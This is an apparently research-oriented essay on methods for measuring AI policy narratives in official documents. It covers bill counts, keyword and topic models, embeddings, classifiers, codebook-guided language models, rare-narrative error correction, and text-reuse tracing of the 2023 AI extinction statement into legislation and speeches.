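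Counts of US state AI bills differ most between collections, even for a single year. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills in 42 states. It includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, which excludes hundreds of others. The Council of State Governments counts 252 measures proposed by states and territories, according to Government Technology (2025). The think tank AEI puts the number above 1,000 in the title *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*. Stanford HAI's count is the lowest, at 150, because it includes only bills that became law. Each count may be correct by its own rule, but a trend that combined years from different collections would be meaningless.

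### Choices that move a count

Counts of AI laws can depend heavily on the search term. Stanford HAI counts a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it accepts that this probably catches only part of state policy. AGORA's codebook, for instance, includes a model example of a text about AI bias that forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has been audited for bias. A state law that used only those words would regulate AI but would not be counted, and neither would a law on deepfakes that used only the term "synthetic media".

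The rule also counts laws that are barely about AI. The 2025 edition's examples for 2024 include a Massachusetts act that provides $1.26 billion for the state's information technology, of which $25 million, or 2 percent, goes to AI. That act counts as much as Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems, which is entirely about AI.

The counting rule affects which states look active. By the AI Index rule, only Missouri and Rhode Island had passed no AI law by the end of 2025. The Council of State Governments counted 12 such states that year. Timing can't explain the whole gap, because the Index counted only seven at the end of 2024. If the Council also meant laws from any year, at least five states had passed a law that contained the phrase but the Council did not consider AI legislation.

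Adding synonyms to a search finds more relevant texts but also more irrelevant ones. The abbreviation "AI", for example, can mean avian influenza or artificial insemination in farm bills. Keyword searches can also inflate estimates of spending. Analysts who searched the US defense research budget for AI terms found programs worth $5.0 billion for 2021, while the Defense Department counted $841 million as AI spending. Most of the money in a program that mentions AI may go to something else, such as the drone that carries the software.

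The unit counted is often an arbitrary choice. In a comparison of debates up to 2020, researchers at the McKinsey Global Institute counted each remark that mentioned AI for Canada and the United Kingdom. For the United States, they counted each event in the Congressional Record, however many members spoke. Similarly, Stanford HAI counts the yearly US defense act, which contains many AI provisions, as one law, while AGORA's staff split it into separate documents.

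Few published counts have a denominator, meaning the total amount of text or number of documents searched. Without one, a rising count may reflect a growing archive. This is a serious problem for counts of central bank documents. The Loop notes that central banks have massively increased their public communication since the 1990s, so a raw count of almost any word would rise. Dividing by the total can also make growth look larger. Members of Congress proposed 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024. They usually introduce fewer bills in the second year of a two-year Congress, so AI's share of all bills probably grew by more than the 29 percent rise in the count.

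International counts also depend on how search terms are translated. Russian nouns and adjectives change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a search for the dictionary form, *искусственный интеллект*, would miss the title of Russia's law on AI experiments in Moscow, which contains *искусственного интеллекта* ("of artificial intelligence"). A careful researcher searches for every form, but totals are comparable between countries only if this was done equally well in every language.

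When documents are missing from an archive, a count can show zero where the true number is higher. Stanford HAI dropped some countries from its 2025 count of laws because it had trouble reaching their databases, and its maps distinguish places without data from places with a count of zero. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* analyzes bills from 43 states, and a reader who assumed full coverage could mistake the other seven for states that proposed no such bills.

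### Sorting bills by what they would do

A bill that bans an AI product and a bill that sets up a committee to study AI each add one to a count. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, set out to separate such bills. They began with about 1.45 million US state bills and used keywords to find 3,124 that they were highly confident were about AI, or roughly one in 460. They could calculate this share because they started from all bills.

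They sorted the keywords into two tiers and checked the results against the AI legislation database of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data at the University of Denver, where Langehennig works, appears to use the same method and explains it in more detail. The first tier covers bills whose main subject is AI, including those that use terms such as "neural network", "deepfake" or "automated decision system". The second covers bills in which AI is a tool or concern within another field, such as health care or hiring.

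The center's staff tested the search patterns on about 650 hand-coded bills and removed 36 patterns that were too general, including "data", "bias", "token" and "temperature", which often appear in bills unrelated to AI. About 128 patterns remain. Hand-coding mainly protects precision, the share of flagged bills that concern AI. The comparison with the NCSL list, which supplies about 2,600 bills since 2019, tests recall, the share of AI bills that the search finds. That test is limited by how well the NCSL's staff defined and found AI bills.

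Langehennig and Roney then had a language model label each of the 3,124 bills as regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people validated the labels. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent, or about 1,930 bills. One in four was purely procedural, creating only a task force, a study or a report. That leaves about 13 percent, or some 400 bills, that promote AI. A simple count of state AI legislation would therefore include roughly 780 bills that set no substantive policy.

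The accuracy of these shares depends on how often the model mislabels bills. If it labeled one in ten regulatory bills as procedural and made no other mistakes, the real regulatory share would be about 69 percent, and the procedural share would be about 18 percent instead of 25. Regulation would still be the largest category, but the claim that a quarter of bills are procedural would be weaker.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) sorted state AI bills by content in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*. They found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, and that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. A falling count may therefore mean that legislators had more urgent problems, even if their views on AI had not changed.

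Langehennig and Roney's measure is a clear improvement on a raw count because it separates talk about policy from actual policy. But what a bill would do is different from the narrative behind it. A ban on election deepfakes and a safety test for the most powerful models are both regulatory, although only the second is likely to come with an extinction narrative. A bill to study catastrophic risks would be procedural, yet it might contain a fuller version of that narrative than any regulatory bill.

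### From more attention to a particular story

The evidence for growing attention to AI is strong because counts with different weaknesses agree. Mentions in legislatures, proposed federal bills and state laws all rose between 2023 and 2024. Mentions in US congressional committee reports rose from 74 in 2021–22 to 136 in 2023–24. Countries whose parliaments discuss AI more also tend to pass more AI laws, although Stanford HAI lists Belgium, Portugal and Russia as exceptions.

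These counts share one weakness, which is that they depend on the phrase "artificial intelligence". Officials may now use it where they would once have written "algorithm" or "automated system", and that would raise every series even if the topics they discuss hadn't changed. Relabeling probably explains some of the increase, but it is a poor explanation for the number of state laws more than doubling in a single year.

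Counts also can't show which direction policy is taking. Stanford HAI searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and found 59 AI-related regulations in 2024 and 58 in 2025. Between those two years, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI and told agencies to undo actions taken under it. Health agencies were prominent in 2024, when the health department alone issued 14 regulations, while the president's own office issued 28 of the 58 in 2025. The nearly unchanged total doesn't reflect this reversal of federal policy, because an order that removes AI rules counts the same as one that imposes them.

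A count of AI mentions also doesn't show which narrative is spreading. In 2019, when mentions at the 16 central banks peaked, the Bank of England's James Proudman gave a speech on how the boards of financial firms should govern their use of AI, and the Dutch central bank published principles for using it responsibly in finance. Both texts treat AI as something for banks to manage. People can write about either subject without believing that AI will speed up economic growth or end humanity, so it would probably be wrong to read the 2019 peak as an early wave of the boom narrative.

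Counting narrower words measures the narratives more directly but creates new errors. In Spain, the country with the most AI mentions, *extinción* is the ordinary word for putting out fires and for ending a contract. Searching only for passages that also mention AI would remove most of those about firefighting. Even then, the count would include texts that discount the extinction narrative, as the Dallas Fed article does.

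## How can a program tell which narrative a passage tells?

To distinguish a ministry that fears human extinction from one that dismisses the idea, researchers need programs that classify passages by meaning. They use six main kinds, which differ in how much meaning they capture and in the errors they make. Most systems with published tests measure something other than AI narratives, usually what central banks say about interest rates, but their errors still show what to expect from a system built to find talk of extinction or an economic boom.

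### Word lists

The simplest method is to list terms that signal a narrative, such as "human extinction" or "loss of control", and have a program score each passage by how many of them it contains. Anyone can read the list and see why a passage got its score.

Word lists can misread a passage because a word on its own carries little context. Silva, Moriya and Veyrune (2025), in *From Text to Quantified Insights*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of central bank communication, give the example of "tightening", which can mean higher interest rates or stricter rules for banks. Negation causes similar errors, since a list that contains "threat to humanity" counts "AI poses no threat to humanity" as a match.

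Researchers can also draw the words from documents. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They collected 91 model policies, sorted them by goal, and looked for terms that were common in one group and rare in the others. These included "export" and "control" for national security, and "risk", "security" and "incident" for safety. The safety terms are so general that they would also flag many texts about food or bridges.

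Lists work better as a first filter. Schmidt and colleagues used one to find newspaper articles that mentioned inflation or price rises, and kept the matching sentence with two sentences on either side. People and a language model then interpreted these excerpts.

### Topic models

A topic model groups documents with similar content and lists the typical words of each group. People then name the groups. The researcher doesn't have to choose the categories in advance. In the University of Lausanne project *Analysing AI-policy narratives*, Mettler and Gündüz used machine learning in this way to find themes across government AI policies, then derived the narratives from the themes by hand.

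For example, Park and colleagues at the BIS mapped central bank speeches in several steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, shortened each speech to bullet points. Another model turned each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A program compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped speeches with similar numbers. It then picked out each group's most distinctive words, and GPT-4o gave each group a short label.

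This produced 49 topics, none of which is AI. Many of the topics are simply places. One has the typical words "denmark", "danish" and "nationalbank". Park and colleagues suggest that central banks in different regions may really have different concerns, or that the program may have picked up little more than local names.

Such a map could easily miss a narrative like extinction. Each group needed at least 50 speeches, so an idea that 40 officials mention in passing can't form one. The bullet-point summaries may also drop a passing sentence before the grouping begins. The number of topics can be arbitrary too. Carvão and colleagues set theirs at ten for each goal, so their program would return ten topics however many themes the texts had.

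Park and colleagues checked their topics with GPT-4o rather than human readers. They had it rate speeches by the European Central Bank as hawkish (leaning toward higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning toward lower ones), and the ratings fitted the period each group of speeches covered. Speeches from the pandemic group, for example, were consistently dovish. This is some evidence that the groups are meaningful, but GPT-4o had also summarized the speeches, so it could have misread the same phrase both times.

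Even a perfect topic model would put passages that warn of extinction and passages that mock those warnings under one topic, such as "AI safety".

### Texts as points in space

The list of numbers that represents a text's meaning is called an embedding. It works like a set of coordinates, and texts with similar meanings get nearby points. Researchers usually measure closeness by the angle between two lists of numbers, a and b:

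similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To find a narrative, a researcher embeds a description of it, such as "advanced AI could end humanity", and looks for passages with similar embeddings. This can find passages that share no words with the description, which a word list can't do.

Carvão and colleagues compared 91 policies with 31 short descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as testing requirements or protection for whistleblowers. They cut the policies into 1,854 overlapping pieces of 200 words and scored each policy by the piece closest to each description. This rule suits a narrative that takes up one sentence in a hundred pages, because averaging over the whole policy would hide a single relevant passage. But it also lets one stray passage set the score for the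 whole policy.

A more serious limit is that closeness measures a text's subject rather than what the text claims about it. Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores don't show whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something. For the same reason, "AI could end humanity" and "AI could never end humanity" would probably get nearby points.

The scores also don't separate related goals well. The 20 policies chosen as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 out of 100 on that goal and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a finding, because defending AI systems against hackers serves both goals. That is reasonable when describing a single bill, but a tool that scores safety policies higher on national security than on safety can't reliably show that a government has moved from one concern to the other.

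They interviewed 24 experts about the goals and the scoring guides, and the experts found the weights in the guides too abstract to criticize. They also spot-checked the tool's classifications of 883 documents from AGORA, the Georgetown archive, against the archive's tags. Interviews like these can show whether a tool's questions are sensible, but the spot checks are better evidence of whether its answers are right.

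### Classifiers trained on hand-coded passages

To build a classifier, people label a few hundred or a few thousand passages, and a program learns from them to label the rest. Silva and colleagues needed to label about 21 million sentences from 169 central banks by topic, tone, intended audience, and whether they were forward-looking or backward-looking.

One study began with 1,200 labeled sentences. An AI model wrote 240 of them, experts wrote another 240, and the other 720 came from real documents. Half of the real sentences were set aside for testing, which left 840 for training. An existing language model was first trained to represent sentences as points in a space, with sentences that shared a label close together and others far apart. Because it trained on pairs, the 840 sentences yielded up to 352,380 examples. A small network then learned to predict a sentence's label from its position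 in that space.

The table compares the result with that of GPT-4o, which received only a list of the permitted labels. Accuracy is the share of all sentences that got the right label. Average recall is the share of each category's sentences that the program found, averaged across categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Label | IMF classifier: accuracy | GPT-4o: accuracy | IMF classifier: average recall | GPT-4o: average recall |
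|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 69% | 73% | 65% | 54% |
| Forward or backward | 92% | 83% | 91% | 55% |
| Audience | 71% | 51% | 70% | 46% |
| Tone | 70% | 70% | 60% | 39% |

On tone, the two were equally accurate, but GPT-4o found a much smaller share of each category on average because it tended to choose common labels. A program could likewise miss most of the extinction narrative and still have high accuracy, because that narrative is rare in official texts.

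The IMF figures probably overstate the classifier's performance a little, because Silva and colleagues also used the 360 test sentences to choose its settings. They did not tune GPT-4o this way. The test also has only about 17 sentences per category, because it covers 20 topics and a category for boilerplate. No label is specific to AI. The closest is "technological innovation and fintech", so a study of AI narratives would need new labels and new examples.

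### Language models with a codebook

A codebook is a set of written rules for labeling texts. Researchers once wrote codebooks only for human coders, but they can now give one to a general language model without training it for the task.

Dominic Jones's *Ornithologist* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, turns the rules into decision trees to measure whether the bank's texts are hawkish or dovish. The system has 66 topics, each with its own tree. A search step picks the topics that fit a paragraph, and a small language model answers the questions in their trees. One question is whether the text describes inflation as a risk, shows that policymakers would tolerate it, or doesn't mention it. The model can only choose from the listed answers. A reader can follow those answers to see where a wrong label came from.

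The trees also cause errors. They had no topic for China, so the model answered questions about trade and currencies when a paragraph was about China. Sometimes the right answer was "none of the above," but the tree didn't offer it, so the model had to choose a wrong one. A codebook for AI narratives needs that option more than most, because without it the model would have to label every neutral paragraph about data centers as a risk or boom narrative.

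Jones checked the system by reading 100 random paragraphs and following the trees by hand. With three labels (dovish, neutral, hawkish), one model agreed with Jones on 65 percent of paragraphs and another on 54 percent. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 38 percent. With only 100 paragraphs, the true figure for the better model could be anywhere from about 55 to 74 percent. Jones also wrote the trees, so the test shows how well the models followed one person's judgment, but not whether other readers would share it.

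Jones could also check the scores against interest rates. The scores helped to predict what the bank would do next, which suggests that they measured something real. Researchers who study AI narratives have no equivalent check, because no regular official decision reveals whether a ministry believes AI could cause human extinction. They therefore depend much more on human readers.

A long document may also tell several stories. In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov uses language models, with people checking the results, to identify the problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy in national AI strategies from 86 countries. Most strategies combine several frames, so the study reports each frame's share of emphasis, since a single label per strategy would discard most of that information.

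A codebook that works for people may not work for a model. When Schmidt and colleagues gave GPT-4o their full codebook, the results were inconsistent. Short examples that each illustrated one rule had helped the human coders but made the model perform worse. A brief set of instructions with seven complete worked examples worked best. They chose this prompt using 20 excerpts and then tested it on 80 others.

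### Extracting causes and effects

Since a narrative links causes to consequences, the most direct method is to list every causal claim in a text. *The Architect and the Clerk* (2026), published by Causal Map, a company that sells software for this purpose, does so for 522 central bank speeches. A language model, working without a codebook, recorded each cause, its effect and a supporting quotation. It found 37,648 claims, about 72 per speech.

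The claims keep the speakers' own wording, so "rising prices" and "inflation" start as separate causes. To combine them, the researchers wrote a short list of general labels, called "magnets", and a program matched each cause and effect to the label closest in meaning. Causes and effects that were not close enough to any label were dropped. After further filtering, the main map showed 3,065 claims, or 8 percent of the total.

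Climate change was too rare to feature much among the main labels, so the researchers had to search the original claims for climate terms and write new labels, which gave a map of 59 claims. Extinction by AI would probably need the same special search, and people would only think to run it if they already suspected the narrative was there. The researchers spot-checked pages and links but gave no accuracy figure, though readers can check any single claim against the stored quotations.

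Schmidt and colleagues report accuracy figures, which causal mapping lacks. Their three coders marked causal claims in 100 newspaper excerpts, discussed every one, and agreed on a list of 291. On the 80 test excerpts, GPT-4o's accuracy against this list was 44 percent, compared with 67 to 74 percent for the individual coders.

On average, GPT-4o found about as many narratives per excerpt as each coder did, but it found too many in excerpts with few and too few in excerpts with many. It reported at least one narrative in all four excerpts that contained none. Four excerpts is a tiny sample, but this error is serious for anyone searching for a rare narrative.

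The comparison favors the humans, because the agreed list came from their own answers. GPT-4o is also two years old and far less capable than today's models, so the gap has probably narrowed. But better models don't remove the difficulty the human coders had. Each coder working alone found 2.2 to 2.4 narratives per excerpt, while the three together settled on 2.9.

### Why rare narratives are hard to measure

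Suppose that 100 of 10,000 paragraphs tell the extinction narrative. A program with a recall of 90 percent finds 90 of them, and it wrongly flags 2 percent of the other paragraphs. Both rates would be better than most of the results above. The next year, the number of paragraphs that tell the narrative doubles to 200.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that tell the narrative | 100 | 200 |
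| Correctly flagged (90%) | 90 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (2% of the rest) | 198 | 196 |
| All flagged paragraphs | 288 | 376 |
| Precision | 31% | 48% |

In the first year, the program flags more than two-thirds of its paragraphs by mistake. In the second year, the narrative appears twice as often, but the program flags only 31 percent more paragraphs. The program is 97.9 percent accurate in the first year, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

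The distortion is much smaller for a common narrative. If 2,000 paragraphs tell the boom narrative, the same program flags 1,960 paragraphs, 92 percent of them correctly. The number of flags rises by 90 percent when the number of boom paragraphs doubles. If both narratives doubled, a chart of the flags would show boom talk rising sharply and extinction talk rising only slightly.

The correction follows from the way flags arise. Let p be the true share of paragraphs that tell the narrative, q the share flagged, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of other paragraphs wrongly flagged. Then:

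q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In year 1, the corrected share is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 100 paragraphs. In year 2, it is (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.02, or 200 paragraphs. The same correction applies when a language model scores what members of Congress say about AI risk.

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimates of r and f, and when a narrative is rare, a small error in f can make the result badly wrong. For example, if researchers estimate f by checking 500 paragraphs that don't tell the narrative and find 10 false flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6 percent. For year 1, the formula gives about 210 paragraphs if the rate is 1 percent and a negative number if it is 3.6 percent.

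The false-positive rate can also change over time. If it rose from 2 to 3 percent while the narrative stayed at 100 paragraphs, the program would flag 387 paragraphs, more than it flagged when the narrative doubled. A banking crisis could raise the rate by filling official texts with talk of collapse.

Having people read every paragraph the program flags is often a better solution. Two coders can read 288 paragraphs in a day or two, keep the 90 real cases and discard the false positives. Recall is still hard to measure, because only 10 missed cases lie among the 9,712 unflagged paragraphs, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Researchers can look for more by embedding a few known cases and reading the unflagged paragraphs closest to them, but this finds the easiest misses first and so tends to overstate recall.

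### Hard cases

Some passages defeat simple methods however large the sample. The examples here are invented, but each is of a kind that official records contain.

A text may mention extinction in order to discount it, as in "Some fear that AI will wipe us out, but we see little evidence for this." A language model can recognize the rejection if the codebook includes an instruction to look for it. The model also needs enough text, because the denial may come a paragraph later, as it does in the Dallas Fed article. A program that labels each paragraph separately would record the first as a warning and the second as doubt about something unnamed.

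Under the codebook by Schmidt and colleagues, coders leave out statements that one thing does not cause another, so a study that records such rejections would have to change that rule.

When a witness at a hearing says "This technology could kill us all," a program might credit the committee with the claim. To avoid this, it needs the speaker's name and role with every passage. Cutting a transcript into 200-word pieces can separate a speech from the name at its start. Under Schmidt and colleagues' useful rule for quotations, coders normally record what the speaker said, but if the statement itself had an effect, they record the act of saying it. "The warning led senators to draft a bill" would therefore be coded as a claim about the warning, not about AI.

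**Irony.** A legislator might say, "No doubt the new parking app will exterminate us by Friday." The speaker's tone makes the irony obvious in the room, but a transcript doesn't record it. With enough context, a model may label the joke correctly, and so may human coders, though they won't always agree. Irony is much more likely in debates than in laws or strategies, so the practical answer is to give it a separate label and check how often coders use it.

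Insurers and bank regulators use "catastrophic risk" to mean events such as a financial crash, not human extinction. Requiring the passage to mention AI rules out some of these uses but not all, because a central bank might warn that AI trading programs could cause a catastrophic crash. Silva and colleagues told their coders to label a sentence's topic by the origin of the problem and not by its effects, since one cause can have effects in many areas. To identify the extinction narrative, a program needs to check both that AI is the cause and that human extinction is the effect.

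A translator can turn "could" into "will" or replace an unusual phrase with a standard one, which may change how a program labels the passage. Silva and colleagues tested for this by translating documents from six languages into English and comparing the labels their classifier gave to both versions. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of labels) to 1 (completely different), the difference never exceeded 0.16. Russian reached about 0.15 on tone, while Spanish was close to zero.

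This is reassuring, but the test compared the mix of labels in whole documents. If translation turned one warning into a neutral sentence and one neutral sentence into a warning, the mix would stay the same. For a rare narrative, researchers should compare the labels passage by passage, with a coder who reads the original language.

### Writing a codebook and checking the coders

A usable codebook breaks a narrative into questions that two strangers would answer in the same way. For extinction, the questions could be:

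1. Is the passage about AI?
2. Does it say that AI could end humanity or permanently escape human control?
3. Whose claim is it: the document's author, a named speaker, or unnamed "others"?
4. Does the author assert the claim, report it or reject it?

Each question needs an "unclear" option, and the codebook needs examples of passages that nearly qualify. The codebook must also define the unit of text, because a whole speech and one of its paragraphs can need different labels. Schmidt and colleagues developed their rules in several workshops with experts and non-experts, and told coders to record doubtful cases and settle them together later.

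Coders should work separately before they discuss anything, so that researchers can measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is misleading for the reason that accuracy is. Suppose that two coders each mark 20 of 1,000 paragraphs as telling the extinction narrative, and only 10 are the same. They agree on 98 percent of paragraphs, almost all of them paragraphs that neither marked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

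κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coders agreed on 10 of the 30 paragraphs that either of them marked, which is also worth reporting.

Low agreement between coders may mean they were careless, but it often means the definition is vague. Revising the rules and coding a fresh sample shows which it was. If trained coders still disagree, a program's score against any one of them means little, so researchers should report how the program compares with each coder and how the coders compare with one another.

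### Later years, new models and famous texts

A program tested on passages from the same years as its training examples can seem more accurate than it will be on later documents. Officials change their vocabulary, and a classifier trained on warnings about "superintelligence" may miss later ones about "loss of control". Park and colleagues note that older topic models had a fixed vocabulary and struggled with new jargon. To check for this, researchers can finalize the prompt or classifier using earlier years, then hand-code a sample from later years and measure recall and false positives again.

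Random sampling across a long period doesn't replace this. Jones read 100 paragraphs from minutes covering about 18 years. That is five or six paragraphs a year, too few to show whether the system worked equally well throughout.

New versions of the language model create a similar problem. Suppose the extinction narrative is still in 100 paragraphs, but researchers switch to a better model that cuts the false-positive rate from 2 to 1 percent. The number of flags falls from 288 to 189, so the narrative appears to shrink by a third. To avoid this, researchers should rerun the whole archive whenever they change models and test the old and new versions on the same hand-coded passages.

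Researchers may not be able to rerun an old version of a model. Schmidt and colleagues used a dated release of GPT-4o and warned that their results will stop being reproducible when OpenAI withdraws it. Silva and colleagues avoided this by building on models they could download and keep, as did Jones. Park and colleagues labeled each speech five times and averaged the results, which evens out random variation but not a model's consistent mistakes.

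A model may also label a famous text based on what it learned in training instead of the text itself. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, for example, has attracted a lot of commentary online. If a model recognizes the statement or its signatories in a policy document, it may label the document as telling an extinction narrative even when the document only describes who signed.

Two of the studies show that this concern is realistic. Park and colleagues deliberately relied on what GPT-4o had learned in training. They gave it only officials' names and the dates of their speeches and asked for the officials' jobs. Its answers agreed with two other sources in about 97 percent of cases. Schmidt and colleagues found that background knowledge distorted the label for an article that blamed inflation on an influx of foreign currency, which was swelling the money supply. GPT-4o recorded the growth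 of the money supply as the cause, which is sound economics but not the cause given in the article.

A model could make a similar mistake with AI narratives by labeling a passage that mentions only "serious risks from advanced AI" as an extinction narrative, because such arguments usually go on to mention extinction. Researchers can test for this by removing names and dates, rewording the passage without changing its meaning, and checking whether the model still gives it the same label. They can also compare the model's accuracy on documents published before and after its training ended. If accuracy is much lower on the newer documents, the model probably relied partly on memory for the older ones, although a change in officials' vocabulary could cause the same drop.

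## How is borrowed wording traced to its source?

A classifier can find official passages that tell the extinction narrative, but it can't show where the officials got the story. Shared wording sometimes can. If a politician's speech contains twenty consecutive words from a campaign group's press release, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Researchers call this text reuse, and they look for it with methods also used to detect plagiarism.

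### Scoring a match

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The organizers wanted people to repeat the idea. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote that they hoped to bring it "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

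Suppose a minister later writes, "the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority for this government". To compare this line with the statement, a program puts both into lower case, strips the punctuation and cuts them into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The statement's opening has 12 words, which give 8 sequences, starting with "mitigating the risk of extinction" and "the risk of extinction from". The minister's line has 13 words, which give 9.

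Five sequences occur in both, from "the risk of extinction from" to "from ai should be a". The opening's other three don't match, because the minister left out "mitigating" and "global". If A is the set of sequences in the source and B the set in the later text, two formulas turn this into a score:

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A| = 5/8 ≈ 0.63

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 5/12 ≈ 0.42

Containment measures how much of the source reappears. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined, which here is 8 + 9 − 5 = 12. If the minister's line appears in a national strategy of 10,000 words, containment stays at 0.63, but Jaccard similarity drops to about 0.0005. Containment therefore works better for comparing a short source with a long document, while Jaccard similarity suits two texts of similar length.

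The length of the sequences also affects which matches are found. A three-word sequence like "should be a" would match thousands of unrelated documents, while ten-word sequences would find no match in the example, because the longest run the two texts share is nine words.

Shared sequences show where to look more closely. An alignment program then extends each match outward, allowing for small changes. Most studies of legislation use the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a 1981 method for comparing genetic sequences. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* explains a simple version, which adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. The nine-word run scores 18. Skipping "global" lowers the score to 17, but matching "priority" raises it to 19, so the program extends the match. It stops there because the texts have nothing in common beyond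 that point.

Many high-scoring matches are worthless, because official texts are full of standard phrases. Almost any two bills from the same legislature share an enacting clause. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, reduce the scores of such matches with a formula:

adjusted score = score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches)

A match that scores 100 keeps 30 points if its similarity to the average match is 0.7, and 90 points if its vocabulary is unusual and its similarity is 0.1.

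The last step is to sort the matching texts by date. The earliest is a candidate for the source, but it may have copied a text that the researcher never collected.

### The statement in the European Parliament

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her annual address to the European Parliament fifteen weeks after the Center for AI Safety published the statement. The official transcript (von der Leyen, 2023) contains all 22 words of the statement in their original order, so containment is 1.

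Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on AI and existential risk, wrote that she "literally echoed" the warning. They are right about the words but leave out that she attributed them to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She did not name the Center for AI Safety, so anyone searching the passage for the organization's name would miss the quotation.

She also made her own view fairly clear. She first told members that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and address climate change, then that they should not underestimate "the very real threats", and then gave the quotation. Within a few lines she had given a mild version of the boom narrative in her own words and endorsed the extinction narrative by quoting other people.

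Bareis and colleagues cite von der Leyen's speech as evidence that the catastrophic narrative is already shaping policy decisions, but the transcript supports only a weaker claim. Her first proposal after the quotation was to adopt the AI Act quickly, and the Commission had put that law forward two years before the statement existed. She also called for an international panel on AI modeled on the IPCC, the climate panel. The statement may have made these proposals easier to defend, but shared wording can't show that it caused them.

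### Copying between bills

Political scientists developed these methods to study laws. Few bills pass in the US Congress, but legislators often move parts of failed bills into successful ones. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp set out to trace those parts in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014, published in a journal in 2015). They split every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into sections, producing 119,704 sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs. They then aligned only the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences, ignoring sequences that occurred more than 100 times.

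Three readers then checked 3,400 of the stronger matches that involved the Obamacare health reform law. Only about 16 percent contained the same policy idea, and the largest group was boilerplate. The researchers trained a filter to remove the boilerplate and chose a cutoff score for the rest. This method found 97 percent of the real matches, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were real. Most of the errors were boilerplate the filter had missed, so the researchers labeled more examples and tightened it.

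The law has 432 substantive sections, and 312 of them matched sections of earlier bills. The manuscript gives the number of these bills as 204 in one place and 232 in another. Only four of them became law themselves. Republicans had sponsored roughly a quarter of the matching bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. Tracing the law only through its official sponsor would lead to a six-page bill about mortgages for members of the armed forces, because the Senate replaced that bill's text with the text of the law.

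Wilkerson and colleagues state that text reuse can't establish causality. They had better evidence for one section, on breaks for nursing mothers at work, because Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had sponsored one of the matching bills, wrote on her website that the provision came from her bill. They also warn that a matching bill may itself be the copy, since a bill that eventually becomes law may be public for months before it passes.

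Linder and colleagues extended the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Requiring identical ten-word sequences seemed too strict for 50 legislatures with different drafting habits, so they used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each bill and aligned it only with those. Fewer than 1 percent of the resulting 225 million matches scored above 100. They found that Republican legislators' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled those of other Democrats.

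To test the scores, they checked whether high-scoring pairs of bills appeared in the same thematic table of the National Conference of State Legislatures. Alignment did slightly better than a simple comparison of vocabulary (0.17 against 0.15, on a measure where guessing scores 0.06). Word order therefore adds little when finding bills on the same subject, though it matters more for working out who copied whom.

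Journalists have used the same idea to look for lobbyists' influence. A two-year investigation by USA Today and its partners found at least 10,000 bills that copied model legislation, template text that companies, industry groups or think tanks write for legislators to introduce.

### Copying in AI bills

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint study that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released in January 2026. The study compared 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. It matched sentences of at least ten words by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of a model bill's sentences had a match of 80 percent or better.

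| Model bill | Author | Similar bills 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday model | Workday, a maker of human resources software (reportedly) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
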